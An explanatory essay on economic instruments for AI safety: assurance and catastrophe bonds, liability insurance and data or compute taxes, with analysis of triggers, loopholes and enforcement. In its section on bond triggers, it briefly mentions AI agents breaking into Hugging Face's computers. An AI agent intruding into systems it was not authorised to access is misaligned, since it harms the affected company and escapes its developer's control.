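American regulators have used assurance bonds for decades. Cornwell and Costanza list bond requirements for companies that inject fluids into wells, drill for oil and gas on public land, or haul timber over public roads. A 1977 federal law requires coal companies to post a bond before opening a surface mine. The regulator returns the bond in stages as the company refills the pit, restores the soil and gets plants growing again.

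Boyd reviewed American rules of this kind and concluded that they significantly improve deterrence, enforcement and the recovery of clean-up costs. He also found that the rules need reform, and that companies have often abandoned environmental obligations they could not or would not pay for.

Mining bonds can fall short in two ways. The regulator may underestimate the cost of restoration, especially if polluted water needs treatment for decades after the mine closes. Or the bond may have no money behind it. The 1977 law lets states accept "self-bonds", in which a financially strong coal company simply promises to pay. Three of the largest American coal producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016 with large self-bonds outstanding. The states did not have to restore all of the companies' mines, because the companies reorganised, but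 for months the states were relying on promises from bankrupt companies.

An AI developer should not be able to post its own promise to pay or its own shares as a bond, because a serious breach would reduce the value of both just when the overseer needed the money. Cash, government debt or a guarantee from an unrelated surety company would be safer.

Mines are also easier to inspect than models. A regulator can see whether a pit has been filled and grass has grown, and restoration eventually ends. For a closed model, the overseer could return the bond after the developer retires the model and passes a final audit. An open-weight model has no such end point, because copies remain in circulation after the developer stops supporting it. A bond for an open-weight model would have to cover the developer's conduct before release and run for a fixed number of years.

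### How a catastrophe bond would work for AI

Insurers have used catastrophe bonds since the 1990s to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for large AI disasters, such as an AI-directed cyberattack on a power grid. A $500 million bond would work as follows:

1. The developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that issues the bond and holds the money.
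2. Investors, mostly hedge funds and specialist insurance funds, buy $500 million of bonds. The vehicle keeps this money, the collateral, in safe assets.
3. The developer makes regular payments, which the vehicle passes to the investors.
4. If a disaster meets the bond's definition, known as the trigger, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to pay claims, and the investors lose it.
5. If nothing meets the trigger before the bond expires, the investors get their money back.

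The vehicle holds every dollar it might have to pay, so victims do not depend on an insurer staying solvent. Holding the full amount also makes the cover expensive. An ordinary insurer can promise far more than it holds because its customers will not all claim at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that catastrophe bonds give insurers access to far more capital than their own industry has, but at a high price.

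Investors usually demand several times the loss they expect. If they expect to lose a share e of the collateral C each year and want m times that as a spread, the payment above the interest on the collateral, the developer pays

m × e × C.

With a multiple of three and $500 million in collateral, the developer pays $15 million a year if the expected loss is 1 percent and $30 million if it is 2 percent. AI Frontiers expects investors to charge more for an unfamiliar risk, and assumes a total payment of 10 to 14 percent of the collateral for an expected loss of 2 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, together they would support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

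#### Whether the price would change behaviour

In the example, halving the risk saves the developer $15 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than seven hours. If the safety work needed to halve the risk cost $20 million a year, the saving would not cover it.

More cover would make the price matter more. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. If five developers shared $5 billion of cover equally, halving the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent would save each of them $30 million a year. That would pay for the safety work in the example, but it is still small compared with the profit from an early release.

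The AI Frontiers proposal would tie each developer's payment to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. To attract investors, developers would have to disclose risk measurements and accept outside audits. Those conditions might improve safety more than the surcharge, especially if regulators licensed only developers that had cover. The index would depend on evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, so a platform would have to produce reliable findings before investors could price the bonds. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* likewise concludes that catastrophe bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits.

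The catastrophe bond could also weaken a developer's incentive to be careful, because it pays part of the developer's bill after a disaster. An assurance bond instead makes a breach more expensive for the developer. Unless the surcharge is large or the developer must cover the first losses itself, the catastrophe bond could protect the company more than it encourages caution. Liability protection for certified developers would weaken the incentive further.

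*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a different version, aimed at harm from AI systems already in use. Investors would judge each system by its expected effects and how predictably it behaved, and developers of riskier or more opaque systems would have to offer higher returns. Developers would write their own triggers, and the paper predicts that investors would penalise weak definitions. But investors lose money when a trigger is met, so they have good reason to accept a narrow trigger that excludes most of the harm victims might suffer, and may even accept a lower return for it.

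### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank learned how hard it is to write triggers when it sold catastrophe bonds for epidemics in 2017. The bonds and related contracts with insurers covered up to $425 million, and donor countries paid the premiums on behalf of the world's poorest countries. The riskier bonds paid investors 11.5 percent above a benchmark interest rate.

Ebola returned to the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed almost 2,300 people, but the World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing. *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (Alloway, 2020) explains that the trigger required at least 20 deaths in each of two countries, and the outbreak did not spread far enough to meet it. The bank sent $61.4 million from a separate cash fund, which a committee could spend without waiting for the trigger.

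Covid-19 met the trigger, but slowly. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions, including at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak, 250 deaths in eligible countries, and exponential growth in cases there. The independent firm that checked the data reported on April 16, 2020 that the disease had met them all. By then, more than five weeks had passed since the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and nearly 150,000 people had died.

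The bonds and contracts then paid $195.84 million to 64 countries, less than half of the total cover. They insured against several diseases, but the larger class mainly covered influenza, and only a sixth of it was available for a coronavirus.

The donors still received more than the $107.2 million they spent on premiums, and Meenan points out in *The future of pandemic financing* that the payout exceeded all the public money invested in the facility. A favourable result in one unusually bad period does not show that the price was fair. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, told Alloway that the bank already had billions in emergency funds and that governments able to borrow should do so before buying insurance. She also thought the triggers had to be late and complicated because investors would otherwise have been too likely to lose their money.

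Insurers who worked on the bonds defended them as a first attempt that produced reusable risk models. The World Bank did not renew them when they expired in July 2020.

A trigger for AI would be harder to define. Epidemiologists count deaths by established rules, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds that no measurable AI event has been accepted as a trigger, which is why a market for these bonds has not formed. Possible signals, such as an outage at an AI provider or the withdrawal of a model, may have little connection with customers' losses.

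The attack on Hugging Face in July would have triggered a bond that paid out whenever an AI agent broke into another company's computers, however small the damage. A bond that required $100 million in court-awarded damages might not pay for years, if at all. AI Frontiers suggests a compromise in which a measurable technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court decision later releases it. Even the move into escrow could take time, given how long OpenAI took to trace the attack to its own agents.

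A trigger based on total losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which model caused them. But a careful developer would then pay for losses caused by a careless rival, which would weaken the incentive to be careful.

Investors might also hesitate because a major AI disaster would probably reduce the value of AI companies' shares at the same time as it wiped out the bonds. Catastrophe bonds normally help investors spread their risk because hurricanes rarely move the stock market, but Covid-19 hit the bonds and the rest of investors' portfolios together. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could offset the losses by betting against technology shares, though that would add to their costs and probably to the price of cover.

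### Harm beyond a developer's assets

A company cannot lose more than it owns. If a developer has assets of $100 billion and its model causes $1 trillion of harm, the developer can pay for at most a tenth of that harm, even if a court holds it fully responsible. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof for the harm it cannot pay for. A $500 million catastrophe bond would cover 0.05 percent of the $1 trillion.

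An assurance bond avoids part of this problem because the developer forfeits it for breaking a safety rule, ideally before any disaster. The bond has to exceed the expected gain from cheating, not the harm that cheating might cause. But it deters only what the rules prohibit, so a developer could follow every rule and still release a model that caused a catastrophe nobody foresaw.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes another approach, drawn from the nuclear industry. A frontier developer alone would be liable for catastrophic events, up to a limit, whether or not it was at fault, and would have to insure against that liability. The public would still bear any harm above the limit. With their own money at stake, insurers could monitor developers, advise them on preventing accidents and lobby for stricter rules. Trout bases these expectations on theory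 and on nuclear insurance, and he does not regard the scheme as a substitute for regulation.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure against disasters no private insurer could cover. Developers would have to join and pay fees that rose with the risk they created. Because they would pay before any disaster, the fee could influence even a developer that a disaster would bankrupt. For example, a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would mean a fee of $1 billion a year, far more than the $30 million spread in the catastrophe bond example. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* also states that a government backstop would have the greatest capacity, but describes it as politically unlikely until a widespread AI failure forces governments to act.

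Friedman (2025) argues for making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage, so that each would have a reason to monitor the others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* discusses a non-profit insurer that developers would own jointly. Five companies with $100 billion in assets each could in theory cover half of a $1 trillion loss, but they could probably cover less in practice because the same disaster would reduce the value of all five. Mutual monitoring would also require rivals to share information about their models, which might raise antitrust problems and expose trade secrets.

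The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses. If a developer's carelessness caused $10 million of harm but could easily have caused $10 billion, the damages would reflect the larger danger, and the developer would pay while it still existed. Courts would have to estimate how close the larger disaster came to happening, and other scholars would limit or bar punitive damages. No payment could compensate for human extinction, so a bond or fee is useful against that risk only if it prevents the disaster.

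### Risks that nobody can price

Costanza and Cornwell distinguish risk, where the probability is known, from true uncertainty, where it is not. Car insurers can price accidents because they have records of millions of them, but nobody has comparable records of AI disasters. In the catastrophe bond example, raising the risk from 1 percent to 2 percent doubles the price, but an expert might struggle to say whether the true risk is 0.1 percent or 10 percent.

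AI Frontiers treats the market as a source of information. If investors refused to buy the bonds at a plausible price, that could mean the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors didn't understand the trigger or already owned too many technology shares. The price would reflect all of these concerns, and a regulator could not easily separate them.

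Trout would instead set the government's fees by surveying experts, including developers' employees. He would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Answers that are more common than the group predicted earn a higher reward, which makes honesty profitable under certain assumptions. The method cannot correct a mistake that every honest expert shares. Developers' employees might also gain more from a low fee for their employer than from the survey's reward.

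To set an assurance bond for a specific breach, the overseer has to estimate the gain from cheating and the chance of catching it. Both are easier to check than the probability of a catastrophe. The overseer could measure its detection rate by asking a trusted team to stage breaches and counting how many its inspectors find.

### Breaches that developers hide

A developer that stands to lose $200 million has a strong reason to conceal a breach. If concealment cuts the chance of detection from one in two to one in five, the bond needed to deter a breach worth $50 million to the developer rises from $100 million to $250 million. The larger bond also gives the developer even more reason to conceal the breach.

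A discount for confession can encourage developers to report breaches, but the reduced penalty must still exceed what they gain from the breach. Suppose the overseer catches one breach in four and holds a $200 million bond. A developer that has already broken the rule expects to lose $50 million by staying silent, so it would confess if doing so cost $40 million. But if the breach is worth $50 million, a developer could plan it, confess and keep $10 million. With a $300 million bond, the expected loss from staying silent rises to $75 million. The overseer could then charge $60 million for a confession, which is less than that expected loss but more than the breach was worth.

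Employees could raise the chance of detection. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases, and a similar rule would give an employee at least $20 million of a forfeited $200 million bond. The reward would offset some of the pressure on staff not to talk to outside evaluators.

An overseer that kept forfeited bonds might invent breaches, as a landlord might invent damage to keep a deposit. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) identifies moral hazard as one of three main limits on such schemes, along with legal restrictions and companies' lack of ready cash. Costanza and Cornwell suggest an independent agency to administer the bonds and a quasi-judicial body to settle disputes over refunds. Forfeited money could also go to victims or the general budget, so that the people judging breaches would not gain from finding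 them.

### The burden on small developers

A $200 million bond equals 1 percent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, but four years' revenue for a start-up that takes in $50 million. Even a surety fee of 5 percent would cost the start-up $10 million a year, if any surety company would accept it.

Costanza and Cornwell accept that bonds favour large businesses and argue that this is the purpose, because a company that cannot afford the damage it might cause should not leave the public to pay for it. Their argument is persuasive for a small company training a model as dangerous as the leading ones, but less so if lawmakers set one bond for everybody, since a company with a modest model would then pay for risks it did not create.

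The deterrence formula allows smaller bonds for smaller gains. If the start-up would gain only $2 million by skipping a test, and the overseer would catch it one time in four, any bond above $8 million is enough. At a surety fee of 5 percent, an $8 million bond costs about $400,000 a year. The smaller bond would deter the breach equally well, but it would leave much less money for victims if the start-up's model caused serious harm. A government could cover that gap from a common fund or require the start-up to buy insurance once its model passed a threshold for dangerous abilities.

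## Data taxes: how they are calculated, collected and avoided

A developer would owe a data tax whenever it trained a large enough model, however careful it had been, whereas it forfeits an assurance bond only if it breaks a rule. Taxing data is an idea at least 15 years old, according to Marquette Today's *Can tax policy help us control artificial intelligence* (2025). Sammet and Wale applied the idea to AI training in their 2023 hackathon report.

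### The formula

The simplest data tax would charge a fixed amount per byte, the unit of storage that holds one letter of plain English text. Sammet and Wale rejected this because it would fall heavily on harmless work that uses a lot of data. A linguist counting the most common words on the internet would owe a fortune, as would researchers who train small models on medical scans or genomes. Their tax therefore depends on the size of the model as well as the amount of data:

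Tax = Φ(P, D_final) − Φ(P, D_initial)

Φ(P, D) = max(P × D × γ − cap, 0)

- P is the number of parameters in the finished model. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.
- D_initial is the amount of data, in bytes, that the model had already trained on before this round of training.
- D_final is the total after this round.
- γ (gamma) is the tax rate, in dollars for each parameter multiplied by each byte. It can differ for text, images and other types of data.
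- The cap is really an allowance. The developer subtracts it from the charge, and owes nothing if the result is below zero.

Φ is the total charge on a model up to a given point. If a model has trained on 30 terabytes (TB, or trillion bytes) of data and its developer adds another 15, the developer pays the charge on 45 TB minus the charge on the first 30. The report's definition of D_final mentions only the data used in the current round, but the subtraction makes sense only if D_final is a running total, and the report's later calculations treat it as one.

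Doubling either the parameters or the data doubles the charge before the allowance. Sammet and Wale considered a steeper formula that would barely tax small models and make very large ones unaffordable. They preferred the linear version because nobody knows how large a dangerous model has to be. Suppose the tax on such a model is $1 trillion, and a breakthrough then lets developers build an equally dangerous one with half the parameters. The linear tax falls to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive. A tax that rose exponentially with size might fall to almost nothing.

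### Checking the examples

To show how the tax would work, Sammet and Wale set the allowance at zero and chose a bill of $1 billion for ChatGPT. They used the figures for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which they gave as 175 billion parameters and 45 TB of text. The rate is then

γ = $1 billion / (175 billion × 45 trillion) ≈ 1.27 × 10^−16.

At this rate, a model that detects skin cancer in photographs would owe 73 cents, based on its 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images.

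The arithmetic is correct, but some of the inputs are doubtful. Sammet and Wale took the 45 TB figure from a blog post. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, gives 45 TB as the compressed size of the web text before filtering. Filtering reduced it to 570 GB. OpenAI then added books, Wikipedia and other text, and trained the model on 300 billion tokens from the mixture. At a typical four bytes per token, that is 1.2 TB. At Sammet and Wale's rate, the tax on GPT-3 would be about $27 million, less than 3 percent of the intended $1 billion.

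The skin-cancer example is more accurate. Lee, Pavlova and colleagues (2022) report in *Cancer-Net SCa* that the model has 800,000 parameters and an accuracy of 84.4 percent. But they shrank each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels before training. At three bytes per pixel, the 17,327 training images take up about 2.6 GB, which would reduce the tax to 26 cents. They also rotated, shifted and flipped images during training, and the formula does not specify whether an altered copy counts as new data. The bill would be trivial either way, but the answers to the same questions could change a large developer's bill by billions of dollars.

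The $1 billion target is also arbitrary. Sammet and Wale describe their proposal as a Pigouvian tax, which, like a carbon tax, makes people pay for the harm their activity does to others. Economists would set such a tax by estimating the harm from one more unit of the activity, but the report gives no estimate of the harm from training GPT-3. Sammet and Wale instead chose a sum about 200 times what they believed the training had cost.

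### How close it comes to a tax on computing

Training a standard language model takes about six computing operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about two to process the token and four to work out how its parameters should change. If T is the number of tokens, then

training operations ≈ 6 × P × T.

This rule is fairly accurate. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares it with a detailed count for three versions of Meta's Llama 2 model and finds that the detailed count is 12 to 20 percent higher.

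With four bytes per token, D equals 4 × T, so the quantity that Sammet and Wale would tax is

P × D = 4 × P × T ≈ two-thirds of the training operations.

For standard models, the data tax is therefore close to a tax on training computation. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If all of those operations were ordinary training on text, the tax would be

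⅔ × 5 × 10^26 × 1.27 × 10^−16 ≈ $42 billion.

Epoch AI estimates that the training cost about $490 million, so the tax would be some 86 times the cost.

If lawmakers kept the $1 billion target for GPT-3 but corrected the amount of data, Grok 4 would owe about $1.6 trillion, because it took about 1,600 times as many operations as GPT-3. At four bytes per token, the 45 TB figure is 11.25 trillion tokens, or 37.5 times the number GPT-3 was trained on, so correcting it makes the rate 37.5 times higher.

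The data tax differs most from a computing tax when a model uses only some of its parameters at a time. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a few specialised parts of the network and leave the rest idle. *ÜberWeb* (2026) gives figures for two models that took similar amounts of computation:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training operations | Data tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
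| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion, all used for every token | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | $146 million |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion, of which 13 billion are used for each token | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | $3.5 billion |

Trinity Large would owe about 24 times as much as Qwen3-8B despite using less computation. If the law counted only the 13 billion parameters that each token passes through, its bill would fall to about $112 million. Sammet and Wale described counting the parameters that training updates, but their formula uses the total in the finished model. Lawmakers would need to specify which parameters count, since the wording would determine which designs developers preferred.

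If the two taxes are so similar, a government might do better to tax computation directly, because cloud companies already record and bill for it. One reason to prefer a data tax is that it would spare other heavy users of computers, such as weather forecasters running physical simulations, but a computation tax could exempt them too if it covered only training AI models.

### How developers could lower the bill

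Developers can change how they train a model in several ways, some of which would greatly reduce the tax. The table assumes Sammet and Wale's rate and no allowance.

| How the developer trains | Total tax |
|---|---|
| 175 billion parameters on 45 TB | $1 billion |
| The same, in three instalments of 15 TB | $1 billion |
| Half the parameters for 40 TB, then the full number for 5 TB | $556 million |
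| Ten models of 17.5 billion parameters, each on a different 4.5 TB | $100 million |
| 175 billion parameters on 1 TB, repeated 45 times, if only the first pass counts | $22 million |
| 1 million parameters on 45 TB, then 175 billion parameters on 1 TB more | $22 million |

#### Splitting the training

Splitting the training into instalments does not reduce the tax. The developer pays about $333 million for each 15 TB instalment, or $1 billion for all three. An allowance would not change this as long as the developer kept a single running total. With a $100 million allowance, it would pay about $233 million for the first instalment and $333 million for each of the others. The total would be $900 million, the same as for training the model in one go.

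A developer could save money by repeatedly passing off a partly trained model as a new one and claiming a fresh allowance each time. To prevent this, Sammet and Wale would treat a model as new only if its parameters started out random or all equal, so changing one parameter in a trained model would not reset the total.

#### Growing a small model

A developer can also reduce the tax by training a small model and enlarging it later. When the enlarged model resumes training, the formula credits the earlier data as if the model had always been its final size. In an extreme case, a developer pays about $5,700 in tax to train a one-million-parameter model on 45 TB, then enlarges it to 175 billion parameters and trains it on another 1 TB. The tax on the final model is $1.022 billion, but the credit for the first 45 TB is $1 billion, so the developer owes only about $22 million more.

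This extreme case would achieve little, because a million parameters can't store much of what 45 TB contains. The developer would also owe about $22 million if it trained the large model from scratch on 1 TB. More realistically, a developer could pay $444 million in tax to train a model half the final size on 40 TB, then double the model's size and pay $111 million for the last 5 TB, saving 44 percent of the original tax.

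Researchers have already developed methods for this, mainly to save computing power. *Scaling Smart* (2024) describes a way to widen a trained model without changing its answers, so that the larger model starts with everything the smaller one has learned. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) reported that such methods were not yet widely used to train large language models. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) described a large model whose developers first trained a half-scale version on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked two copies of its layers. *UpLoop* (2026) enlarges a model twice, starting with a quarter of its final layers.

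The government could close the gap by giving credit only for tax the developer had paid. The enlarged model would then owe the full $1 billion, as if it had been full-sized from the start. But the developer did use less computation, because the smaller model needed fewer operations per token. The government could therefore leave the rule alone if it wanted to tax computation, but it should close the gap if it wanted to tax powerful models, at least when the larger model keeps most of what the smaller one learned.

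#### Repeated and synthetic data

The tax also depends on whether "data" means the dataset or the data the model processes, including repeats. GPT-3 was trained on its Wikipedia text 3.4 times but on less than half of its filtered web text. If the law counted only the size of the dataset, a developer could repeat 1 TB 45 times and pay $22 million instead of $1 billion. The model would learn less from each repetition, which limits the value of this loophole. Counting every token the model processes would close the loophole.

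Synthetic data, which is generated by other models, is harder to tax. A developer could use an existing model to condense 45 TB of web pages into 5 TB of clear explanations, then train a new model on those. The tax on a model with 175 billion parameters would fall from $1 billion to $111 million. The government could set a higher γ for synthetic text, but it would then have to distinguish synthetic text from human writing. The developer could also generate the text on its own computers, leaving no purchase or download for an inspector to find.

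#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs very little outside data, because the model generates most of the text as it attempts each task many times. A developer might start with 100,000 mathematics problems that take up 100 MB. If the model made 1,000 attempts at each problem and wrote 5,000 tokens per attempt, it would produce 500 billion tokens, or about 2 TB of text. A developer with a 175-billion-parameter model would pay about $2,200 if the tax covered only the original problems, and about $44 million if it also covered the generated text.

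Even $44 million would understate the computation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the operations needed to write the attempts, compare them with a reference model and update the parameters. These total about 10 per parameter for each token, compared with six in ordinary training. As developers move more of their work to reinforcement learning, a tax on outside data will miss more of what makes their models capable.

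### The forum debate

Sammet and Wale posted their report on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for criticism. The most thorough came from James Lester, who argued that AI training is unlike carbon pollution. A thousand drivers do roughly a thousand times as much harm as one, so charging them all at the same rate makes sense. But he believes that the first company to build a more capable model creates most of the catastrophic risk, because it advances the technology, while later companies with similar models add less. Once GPT-5 existed, he wrote, charging $1 billion to train something like ChatGPT would have no effect on the risk.

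He suggested taxing only models near the frontier. For example, a new model might be taxed in proportion to how far its parameter count exceeded 30 percent of the leading model's. If the leading model had one trillion parameters, the threshold would be 300 billion, and a new model with 400 billion would be taxed on the extra 100 billion. If the leading model's count then rose to two trillion, the threshold would rise to 600 billion, and a new model with 400 billion would not be taxed.

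Lester thought licensing would work better than any tax. He estimated that fewer than five companies had a realistic chance of winning the race to AGI and no more than about 20 could meaningfully advance it. With so few companies, an international body could require each one to get permission before training a model above the frontier. A tax is more useful when a government must influence millions of people it cannot supervise individually.

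Lester's argument is strongest for risks that depend on who reaches a new ability first. It is weaker for misuse, because a criminal could use a model that is a year behind the frontier, and every poorly protected copy gives criminals another option. Lester acknowledged that his case rested on an intuition about how risk relates to a model's size. He also thought the tax made sense as a way to redistribute wealth. The authors replied that they had been having similar thoughts and that his comment clarified many of them, and they did not defend the tax against his criticism.

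Another commenter, kpurens, raised the problem of enforcement. Carbon taxes have never gained worldwide support, and a company could avoid a data tax by renting computers in a more permissive country. Sammet and Wale's report had suggested an international organisation to monitor the tax, modelled on bodies such as the World Trade Organization, but a country that expected to attract AI companies would have little reason to join.

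The same commenter suggested that developers could train separate components and combine them into a larger system. Ten models, each with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data, would owe $100 million in total, a tenth of the tax on one large model. With an allowance of $10 million or more per model, they would owe nothing. Sammet and Wale doubted that this would work for the most advanced systems, because they thought a model had to be large during training to learn very complex tasks. They asked for evidence that the approach could work. A third commenter was more hopeful about enforcement because AI training takes place in a small number of large data centres.

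The tax could also protect established companies. A developer that had trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 40 TB before the law took effect would pay $111 million to continue to 45 TB, while a newcomer would pay $1 billion to reach the same point. Sammet and Wale recognised that this advantage would be strong and suggested spending some of the revenue to reduce inequality, but that would not help a start-up that couldn't afford the tax.

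### Why data are hard to measure

A dataset is harder for a tax office to inspect than a data centre because it may fit on a few hard drives. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) explains that people can copy data at almost no cost and use them without leaving less for anyone else. They can also encrypt data or move them through hidden channels. A fuel tax works partly because burning fuel uses it up, but a developer still has the whole dataset after training on it, so an inspector can't calculate how much data it used from what is left.

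Sammet and Wale would rely mainly on records. Before training a large model, a developer would write a risk analysis that included the planned number of parameters and amount of data. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models, would log which network ran and how much data passed through it. Developers would keep these logs for at least a year, and a government would treat deleting the logging function as serious tax evasion. Researchers would also keep a laboratory notebook of their experiments, as chemists and biologists do.

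Such logs might show fairly accurately how much data was processed, but they would be less useful for identifying its type. If γ were lower for images than for text, a developer could save money by training on images of text. The inspector would need to examine the data as well as the logs, and the data might include private records.

Inspectors might eventually be able to verify a developer's data with a method called proof of training data. In one version, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data used between them. An inspector then repeats a few short stretches of training and checks that they produce the saved results. This could expose a developer that had left out part of its dataset, although Hausenloy and colleagues describe the technique as still emerging. They also propose that developers above a certain size report the size, sources, composition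 and filtering methods of their datasets to a government auditor.

Without such reports, a government would have to guess. Anthropic does not publish how much computation it uses to train its models, so Epoch AI estimates it from clues such as the company's comments on cost. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 operations. At Sammet and Wale's rate, the tax could be between about $930 million and $8.5 billion. Lester's threshold would face the same problem, because it depends on the number of parameters in the leading model. His example assumed that GPT-4 had about 100 trillion parameters, but OpenAI had never published the number.

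### What a register would add

A register of frontier models would give the tax office most of the information it needs. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a register that Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly first proposed in 2023. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government before deploying them in the country. They would disclose each model's number of parameters, the amount of computation and data used, the data's sources, the tests carried out, and what they knew about the model's abilities and risks. The government would keep this information confidential and punish false or incomplete entries.

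Hadfield compares the proposed register of AI models with the land registers that early states used to find out who owned each field and owed tax on it. She wants officials to understand an industry they now know mostly through what companies choose to reveal. She does not propose a data tax, and models would not have to meet any safety standard to be registered. The United States has no such register, though China registers algorithms and chatbots.

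The register would also make it harder to avoid tax by moving abroad. Businesses that buy AI services would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee has the right to work, and could face penalties if they didn't. A developer that trained its model overseas would still need to register it before American businesses could legally buy it, and the government could make payment of the tax a condition of registration. Hadfield points out that suspending a model's registration could quickly take it off the market if a serious danger emerged.

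Developers could leave models they use only internally unregistered, because no outside buyers would check. Adding a tax could also make the register less accurate, since developers would have a much stronger reason to understate their data. At Sammet and Wale's rate, hiding a tenth of Grok 4's data would save its developer about $4 billion. Officials would then need far more auditors, and companies might resist a register they would otherwise have accepted. A government could set up the register first and add a tax once it had checked how reliable the entries were.

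### Permits, use and shared data

#### Tradable computing permits

A government could limit the total amount of frontier training instead of setting a price for it. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a 2026 World Economic Forum article by Christoph, proposes a system like the European Union's market for carbon permits. A regulator would cap the computation available for high-stakes training runs in a given period and issue permits that developers could trade. A developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same computation.

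Suppose permits cost $100 million for every 10^26 operations. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would normally spend $500 million. If independent evaluators gave it a risk multiplier of 0.8, it would need permits for only 4 × 10^26 operations and spend $400 million. A careless developer with a multiplier of 1.5 would spend $750 million for the same run. Unlike the data tax, the multiplier gives developers a reason to improve their safeguards.

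The multiplier would also put pressure on evaluators. In this example, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.9 would save the developer $50 million, many times what an audit costs. That strengthens the case for giving the developer no say in who evaluates it.

Christoph would enforce the system through random audits and rising penalties, and would spend revenue from permit auctions on audit and testing capacity in countries that lack it. He accepts that developers might split their training into smaller runs to stay below the threshold, and that governments could misuse the monitoring to spy on companies. In the early years of the European carbon market, regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed, although emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by about 47 percent. An AI regulator could easily issue too many permits as well, because it would have to guess how much training was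 safe.

#### A tax on use

*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing the tokens that models process for customers. The tax would apply at the point of sale, so a government could collect it in the country where people used a model, even if the developer had trained the model elsewhere. The tax is intended to protect public finances if AI replaces workers who pay income tax, rather than to prevent catastrophes.

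A token tax could provide steadier funding for oversight than a charge on occasional training runs. At one cent per million tokens, a company that sold a quadrillion tokens a year would pay $10 million. But a developer would owe nothing on a dangerous model it never sold.

#### Paying for what came from everyone

In *AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity* (2026), Vincent starts from the idea that AI companies profit from a "data commons" of writing, computer code and other material that the public created. A government would assume that a fixed share of the profit from any highly capable model came from this commons, rather than counting bytes. The company could reduce that share by showing that its model's abilities came from data it had licensed or otherwise acquired fairly.

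In his example, a system earns $10 billion a year in profits beyond what a competitive business would make. The government assumes that half came from the commons, so the company would owe tax on $5 billion. If it could show that half of the data behind the model's abilities came from approved sources, it would owe tax on $2.5 billion. At a tax rate of 20 percent, its bill would fall from $1 billion to $500 million.

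To get the reduction, the company would list its datasets, prove how it acquired each one and show how much it used each in training. It would also run experiments to measure how each dataset affected the model's abilities, for example by training a smaller model without it. Accredited auditors would review the evidence, tax authorities would set the rules and courts would settle disputes. Synthetic data would carry the same obligations as the material used to train the model that generated it. This would close a loophole in Sammet and Wale's formula if the auditors could trace that material.

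Tracing an ability to its source is difficult, as Vincent acknowledges, because better algorithms and more computation also improve models. The tax would rise with a model's measured capability, so a developer would save money if evaluators underestimated that capability. The tax reduction for paying for data would also have little to do with safety, since a company could pay for every virology paper it used and still build a model that helped people make biological weapons.

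### A tax that succeeds raises less money

Economists disagree about whether governments should tax computing. Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that a tax on training would raise costs for every business that uses AI, including drug companies and weather services. The increase would be serious if the tax were high. However, a developer pays a training tax once, so it does not raise the cost of serving each additional customer. The tax might mainly lead companies to train fewer models, leaving customers with less choice.

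Sammet and Wale want developers to train fewer models, but fewer training runs mean less revenue at any given tax rate. Suppose developers would carry out ten large training runs a year without a tax, and every $100 million of tax per run leads them to cancel one. At $100 million, nine runs go ahead and the government collects $900 million. At $500 million, five go ahead and it collects $2.5 billion. At $900 million, only one goes ahead and revenue falls back to $900 million, and at $1 billion there are no runs and no revenue.

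A testing body funded by this revenue would receive the most money from a tax of $500 million per run, even if a tax of $900 million would make the public safer. It would also have a reason to oppose a ban on large training runs. If training stopped, the body would lose this revenue but still have work to do, because people would continue to use existing models and someone would have to look for hidden training runs.

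A tax meant only to pay for oversight could be much lower. A government could raise $50 million a year by collecting $10 million from each of five training runs the size of Grok 4's, about 2 percent of each run's estimated cost. This charge is less than a four-thousandth of the $42 billion bill under Sammet and Wale's rate, and it would probably not stop anyone from training a model. Thomas's proposed charge on computing suppliers would also fund oversight and would spread the cost more widely.

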